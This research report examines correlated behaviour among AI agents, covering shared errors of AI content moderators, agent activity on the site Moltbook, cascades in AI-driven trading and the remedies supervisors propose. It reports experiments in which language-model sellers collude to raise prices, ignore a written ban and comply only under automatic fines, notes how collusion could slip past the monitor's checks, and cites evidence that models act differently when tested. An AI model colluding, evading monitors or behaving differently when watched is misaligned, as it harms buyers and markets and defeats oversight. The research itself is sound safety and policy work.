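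Estimates of how often AI moderators agree vary widely, partly because the tests differ. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* and gave several models Bluesky's moderation policy. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.78 for agreement with each other, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed even more on the other posts. Many of their disagreements were about degree, such as whether a post was "sexual" or "porn", or whether it was rude enough to label.

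In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) found much larger differences. They gave seven moderation systems 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 with Google's Perspective to 0.94 with Mistral's moderation service. The systems were most consistent about attacks based on sexual orientation, gender and race, and least consistent about those based on education, interests and class.

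These scores exaggerate how much the systems would disagree in practice, because two systems that give a sentence 0.6 and 0.9 may both remove it. Fasching and Lelkes also chose not to give the models a definition of hate speech, whereas even the shortest prompt in the Bluesky study described each label. Some of the agreement on Bluesky posts may therefore come from the models sharing those descriptions. Platforms that used different models but copied one another's policies would still have that source of agreement.

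Older, specialised classifiers agree less. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026), agreement between most pairs of four classifiers was below 0.20 on a similar scale. One pair reached 0.38 on one test, possibly because the two had similar training data or designs.

Instructions can also make copies of one model disagree. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) assigned personas with different ideologies to copies of Llama 3.1 70B. The copies' agreement was 0.70 on one set of posts and 0.39 on another.

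### The mistakes moderators share

An overall agreement score does not measure how often moderators make the same mistakes. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, people judged 27 to be unsafe, and each of the four main models missed between 33% and 42% of them. Two models that each miss a third of unsafe posts would both miss about 11% of them if their errors were independent, and 33% if they missed exactly the same posts. The published miss rates fit either case, and 27 posts are too few for a precise estimate.

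Slurs are a likely source of shared mistakes, because people sometimes use them in a friendly way or reclaim a slur aimed at their own group. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), models agreed poorly with people about such posts, with agreement scores between −0.10 and 0.30. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service, which come from unrelated companies, made the same mistake. Both flagged slurs even in sentences that praised the group, while the other systems gave more weight to overall sentiment, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work.

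Models can also miss the same kind of harm. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), two models missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

Other models err in opposite directions. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content, while OLMo 2 7B wrongly flagged 10% but missed 54% of harmful content. If a platform removed only what both models flagged, their diversity would prevent some joint errors, but moderation would still be poor. The platform would wrongly remove at most 10% of harmless posts and miss at least 54% of harmful ones.

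### One classifier on many platforms

Bluesky automates six of its nine main labels through a single company, Hive. Any other platform that bought the same labels would make the same mistakes. *Accountability Infrastructure* (2023) warned that sharing data or models in this way could create a monoculture across platforms, though it did not measure one.

Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 5% of harmless posts, and someone publishes a harmless post on five platforms. If all five use that classifier, there is a 5% chance that the post disappears everywhere. If they use five equally accurate classifiers with independent errors, the average number of removals is the same, but there is a 23% chance that at least one platform removes the post and almost no chance that all five do.

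Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that someone is shut out everywhere. Monoculture does make this more likely in this example, but real classifiers share some errors, so the increase would be smaller.

A joint error like this usually comes from a common shock (here, the post itself) and a shared disposition. Correcting the classifier fixes the error everywhere.

Moderation becomes a cascade if AI moderators can see one another's flags or removals and treat them as evidence. Suppose ten platforms review a harmless post in turn. Each has a 5% chance of removing it if no earlier platform has, and a 50% chance if one has. The post survives on all ten about 60% of the time, the same as if the platforms worked separately. But when at least one platform removes it, an average of 3.5 do, compared with 1.2 if none could see the others' decisions. Correcting the first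 platform's mistake may not restore the post on the others.

The jump from 5% to 50% is an assumption, and it may be too large. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested usually resisted a unanimous wrong answer, though those questions had clear right answers, which moderation decisions often lack. Neither Majumdar and colleagues nor Fasching and Lelkes showed a model another moderator's verdict on the same post, so their results cannot provide a better estimate.

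A slower cascade could spread through precedents. Majumdar and colleagues found that models moderated about as well from examples of past decisions as from written rules. If a platform added its models' own decisions to those examples, one early mistake could lead to more mistakes on similar posts. The study measured accuracy and did not test for this feedback.

### Moltbook and the people behind it

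Moltbook provides observational evidence about agents in use. It is a discussion site for AI agents to post, comment and vote, and it opened on 28 January 2026. The site drew worldwide attention when agents there appeared to found a religion and declare hostility towards humanity. Meta bought it in March, according to a Reuters story cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

Much of the activity on Moltbook was not independent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts controlling the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and people could post as any agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments during the two weeks that Li studied.

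Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate human from automated activity. Most agents used OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li counts agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous, because regular posting suggests automation, and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced, because irregular posting suggests that a person intervened. Among agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

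The method probably undercounts autonomous agents. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time has a ratio of √0.5, or about 0.71, so it falls in the unclear group. The site also shut down for 44 hours during the study. If the calculation includes that gap, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would have a ratio slightly above 1 and count as human-influenced.

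Li used the shutdown to check the method. The restart required owners to reconnect their agents, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterward had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is good evidence that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but those owners did not necessarily write the agents' posts.

Li also traced six viral topics, including the religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if only 15.3% of agents count as autonomous, six starters picked at random would include none of them 37% of the time. Even if a person started a topic, it could still have spread as a cascade, with agents copying the post from one another.

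### Whether anything cascaded on Moltbook

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) reports 10,323 "information cascades" among 90,704 Moltbook agents. It counts a cascade whenever at least two agents used the same phrase of two to five words. Two agents could easily do that without reading each other, since they might run on the same model or discuss the same news. A few of these cascades were very large and most were small, but ordinary language also has a few very common phrases and many rare ones.

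Yee and Koh also estimated how an agent's chance of using a phrase changed with the number of times it had encountered the phrase, *n*:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(4.88 − 0.328*n* + 0.0074*n*²))

The paper concludes that repeated exposure has diminishing returns, unlike exposure to behaviours that need reinforcement from several sources. If *n* is a simple count of exposures, however, the formula gives a chance of 0.8% with no exposures, 9% after ten and 22% after twenty. Each of the first dozen or so exposures adds more than the one before. The returns diminish only on the logarithmic scale used in the regression, so the result is compatible with agents that have thresholds.

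A second analysis in the same paper gives the opposite result, with each further exposure linked to a 47% lower rate of adoption. This may be because agents that have seen a phrase many times without using it were never likely to use it. Neither analysis compares agents that saw a phrase with similar agents that did not. The data also do not record which model each agent used, so they cannot show whether copies of one model influenced one another more.

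Other studies found little lasting influence. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that commenting on a post had no measurable effect on what an agent wrote later. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, leaving few long chains along which anything could spread. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) attributes the distinct language of Moltbook's communities to similar agents gathering in the same place, not to agents changing to fit in.

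The best signs of agents reacting to one another come from *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and hostile posts early in a thread were followed by more conflict in later replies. The agents rarely escalated these conflicts and tended to disengage, so the hostility did not grow like a cascade. A provocative topic could have caused both the early and the later hostility. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) likewise warns that links between replies show association, not cause.

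*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Agents may have followed earlier votes, but the same concentration could arise if the site displayed a few posts prominently or if one owner's many agents voted together.

None of these studies established a true cascade on Moltbook, because none could tell whether agents were copying one another or acting alike because of shared models, shared instructions or human direction. The site could have tested for a cascade by giving one extra upvote to randomly chosen new posts and comparing them with the rest. If the extra vote had led to more votes, and those to more in turn, the agents would have been following one another.

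## Tests of measures against cascades

Most stock exchanges already defend against cascades with circuit breakers, which halt or limit trading once the price has moved by a set amount. A halt gives buyers time to arrive, but it does not remove anyone's reason to sell, so if no buyers come it only delays the fall. Suppose the loop gain is 0.9, so a further 1% fall would grow to 10%. If enough buyers arrive during the halt to halve the price impact of each sale, the gain drops to 0.45 and the same fall grows to only 1.8%.

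### Trading halts in practice

In the United States, all stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall brings another halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. During the pandemic crash, the 7% rule stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The index ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%. The exchanges and trading firms that reviewed the halts concluded that the halts had calmed the market. But prices might have steadied anyway, and on three of the four days the index still finished more than 7% down.

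China had a worse experience with trading halts. Under a rule introduced at the start of January 2016, a 5% fall in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule the next day. Because the two limits were so close together, investors who feared being unable to sell until the following day had good reason to sell as soon as the pause ended.

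The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this danger in 1994. In what is called the magnet effect, traders who expect a halt sell earlier, which makes the halt more likely. A published limit can thus create a common threshold, just above the limit, for investors who would otherwise sell at different prices. The evidence is mixed. In a 2003 study of Taiwanese stocks, Cho, Russell and colleagues found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit, which matters more in a crash. AI agents could strengthen the effect if many of them respond to the distance to the limit in the same way.

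A halt also requires someone who can stop the trading. Speaking for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in June, Adrian (2026, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*) warned that fast automated trading may spread to less liquid markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well. An exchange handles all its orders and can refuse new ones, but many bonds trade through private deals between dealers and clients. No single operator can stop all of those deals, and there may be no current price to trigger a halt. If an asset trades in several places, a halt in one can send sellers to the others, as happened with some stocks in May 2010. Halting the stock market also does not stop investors from withdrawing money from a fund.

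In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need a guardrail that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. UK and EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. A market-wide switch aimed at one faulty model would be harder to build, because exchanges would need to know which orders came from that model. Switching off every AI agent would avoid this problem but would also remove the agents that were buying.

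### Varying and slowing automatic sales

Kohli tested several remedies in the simulated market of AI advisers, with agents holding 5% of the market. For each run with a remedy, Kohli did another without it, using the same stock returns, clients and opinions. The table shows how each remedy changed the tail loss, which is the fall that the agents' own trades cause in the worst five-day periods.

| Remedy | Change in tail loss | Margin of error, in points |
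|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% | ±5 |
| Opinions that depend more on each client's circumstances | +6% | ±3 |
| Random noise added to opinions | +12% | ±4 |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% | ±6 |
| Cap on the agents' combined trading | −35% | ±4 |
| Varied risk rules | −52% | ±6 |
| Spread trades, cap and varied rules together | −63% | ±4 |

Varied risk rules account for most of the combined effect. In the standard market, a rise in volatility from 20% to 25% makes every client with a volatility target sell a fifth of their stock. If the clients' limits were instead spread evenly between 15% and 35%, the same rise would make them sell only about 7% of their stock on average, because half would still be below their limits.

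The cap restricts the agents to 10% of normal daily trading once their combined orders exceed 20%. It is much easier to tolerate with the other two measures in place, because it then restricted trading on only 0.7% of days, compared with 14.6% on its own.

Using more providers did not help because it changed the agents' opinions about stocks but not their risk rules. Adding random noise to the opinions backfired. At the highest noise level tested, agents traded about ten times as much, which cost clients the equivalent of 2.3 percentage points of return a year.

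The best remedy also depends on the type of risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the rules cut the tail loss by 65%, while spreading trades over five days cut it by 19%. Spreading trades helped less because the volatility that triggered the sales came mostly from outside news. When every agent had a drawdown rule, which sells after a portfolio has lost a set amount, spreading trades cut the tail loss by 34%. Varying the drawdown rules had no clear effect, because clients with different shares of their money in stocks already reached their loss limits at different times.

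### When a mix of models helps

Kohli's test of provider errors showed that having many providers limits the damage when one of them makes a mistake. Provider diversity made no difference when the same false story misled every provider, but the combined measures reduced the fall in that case from 122 to 64 basis points.

Kohli also recommends model diversity against crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same few stocks. The benefit in the simulations was small. Among agents that traded heavily on their opinions, ten equal providers reduced crowding by 5%, with a margin of error of 3 points. Tailoring opinions more closely to each client reduced it by 15%. The experiments with pricing agents support mixing models more strongly, since mixed markets generally had lower prices.

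When Kohli tested 14 alternatives to the simulation's assumptions, including different levels of price impact, the reduction, originally 63%, stayed between 59% and 70%. In the replay of the 2020 crash, with agents holding 10% of the market, the combined measures cut the extra fall from 858 to 252 basis points. The margin of error on the 252-point figure is 263 points, so the true benefit could be much larger or smaller.

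None of the 14 alternatives included traders who anticipate the agents' sales, as some traders anticipated the portfolio insurers' sales in 1987. An agent that spreads its sales over five days would give such traders more time to act. Kohli acknowledges that traders might exploit the agents in this way, or might steady the market by buying from them.

Varied rules could also help less in a market with a higher loop gain than Kohli's. Where each sale makes the next much more likely, spreading out the limits leaves some agents always close to selling, which can keep a cascade going. Varied rules also expose clients with looser limits to more risk than the standard rule would allow. Kohli found no measurable harm to clients on average, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

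### Instructions and penalties

Researchers have also tried to change how agents behave, mostly in experiments on collusion. Garra tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers given the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92.

| Remedy | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 7 of 7 |
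| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | $1.58 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty for high prices | $1.51 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | $1.33 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty reduced the profit that each agent saw:

reported profit = actual profit − φ*X*

Here *X* is the overcharge a seller has built up, and φ is the chance of detection, which rises with the average market price. The agents did not know this formula, and their notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, but they found high prices less profitable.

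A real regulator would struggle to copy this penalty because it depends on the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the simulation's demand formula. Adding a third seller didn't require knowing that price, but it increased competition as well as disrupting the other two sellers, and the experiment cannot separate those effects. The competitive price is also lower with a third seller, at about $1.38. Seven runs per remedy are too few to rank the remedies precisely.

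In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in which two firms chose how much of two products to make. The firms can collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers ran six pairs of models, three of them mixed, 15 times each under each set of rules.

Without rules, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the prompts did not reliably improve this. With automatic enforcement, the share fell to 5.6%. A monitoring program issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could regain good standing by changing their behaviour.

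Buyers may have gained less than this suggests. The program checked for firms that specialised in one product or dominated its sales, and the researchers used the same two signs to define severe collusion. Two firms could avoid showing either sign by splitting the sales of each product evenly, yet still produce too little and keep prices high.

Breeden suggests that agents' goals might include public policy objectives. These results suggest that agents under pressure to make money might ignore such a goal if it were only a line in the prompt, as they ignored the written ban. Penalties work better in these experiments, but agents need many rounds to learn from lower profits. They may not get those rounds in a crash, and a fine for selling could also punish agents that sell for good reason.

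Another approach is to change what agents see. Hiding other agents' choices prevents direct copying but does not change a disposition the agents share. Giving them different information can help with that, as it did in the fund game, where private estimates led identical copies to different decisions. A market cannot hide its price, but a moderation platform could require an agent to record its own verdict before it sees other platforms' flags.

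### Measuring joint action across firms

A firm can see its own agents' trades but not those of its competitors. Kohli proposes a way for a supervisor to measure the correlation between clients' trades without seeing any individual trade. Each firm rescales every client's net purchases so that they average zero and have a variance of 1, with sales counting as negative. It then adds them up and reports only the total. If *S* is the daily total for all *N* clients, then

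*N*eff = *N*² / average of *S*²

If 1,000 clients act independently, their purchases and sales mostly cancel out, and *S* is typically about 32 in either direction. At a correlation of 0.3, *S* is typically about 548, which gives the same effective number as before, 3.3.

Encryption can hide each firm's total while revealing the sum, and a little random noise can protect individual clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tested, the noise typically changed the estimate by only 0.2%. But when the noisy estimate controlled the trading cap, the cap took effect on many extra days. These extra days disappeared with 10 million clients.

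The correlation between agents' trades, even when measured precisely, may be a poor warning of a crash. Across Kohli's 240 randomly chosen markets, it explained about 1% of the variation in later tail losses, while the index based on the agents' total orders explained 56%. Correlation measures the similarity of trades but not their size. Total orders are therefore the better choice for supervisors who can collect only one figure. Neither figure distinguishes agents copying one another from agents responding to the same news.

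A stress simulation can help answer that question. Breeden described multi-round exercises in which supervisors study how firms behave as they learn of one another's actions. If the outside scenario stays the same between rounds, any change in a firm's planned sales is mostly a reaction to the other firms. Firms could enter their AI agents in such an exercise instead of having managers guess what the agents would do. But Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so an exercise that produced no cascade would offer limited reassurance.

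### Supervisors' proposals and the rules in force

The Bank of England has moved from general warnings towards testing. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that in May 2024 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI traders could make markets more brittle and called for rigorous testing before firms use them. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

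The Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected this in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the Bank's planned tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off. The tests may eventually answer the criticism, but they do not yet limit what agents may do.

In its November stability report, the Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. Business Quarter reported that the Financial Policy Committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, but wanted safeguards to grow as agents gained authority. It also recognised that agents could speed up withdrawals and sales even when each agent works as intended.

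Rules that apply to one firm at a time are weak against that possibility. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together authorities from the major economies, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, covering management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These practices could catch a faulty agent, but a thousand sound agents with the same loss limit could pass every firm's tests and still sell at the same time. FSB practices also have no legal force unless national authorities adopt them.

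Adrian, at the IMF, prioritizes clear responsibility for decisions, attention to speed, and enough explanation of how agents work for supervisors to judge their risks. He does not think supervisors need to understand every technical detail. Academic advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, went further in December 2025. Their non-binding recommendations included stronger circuit breakers, revised capital and liquidity requirements, and labels that disclose the use of AI in financial products.

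The binding rules most relevant to a sell-off, including exchange halts and the controls that firms must place on algorithmic trading, predate the current agents. Breeden said in June that the UK's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve every action.

Some financial firms have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter. The restrictions could slow a run in which thousands of customers' agents try to move deposits at once. They could also stop customers from using an agent to find a better savings rate, and they leave the firms' own agents free to act.
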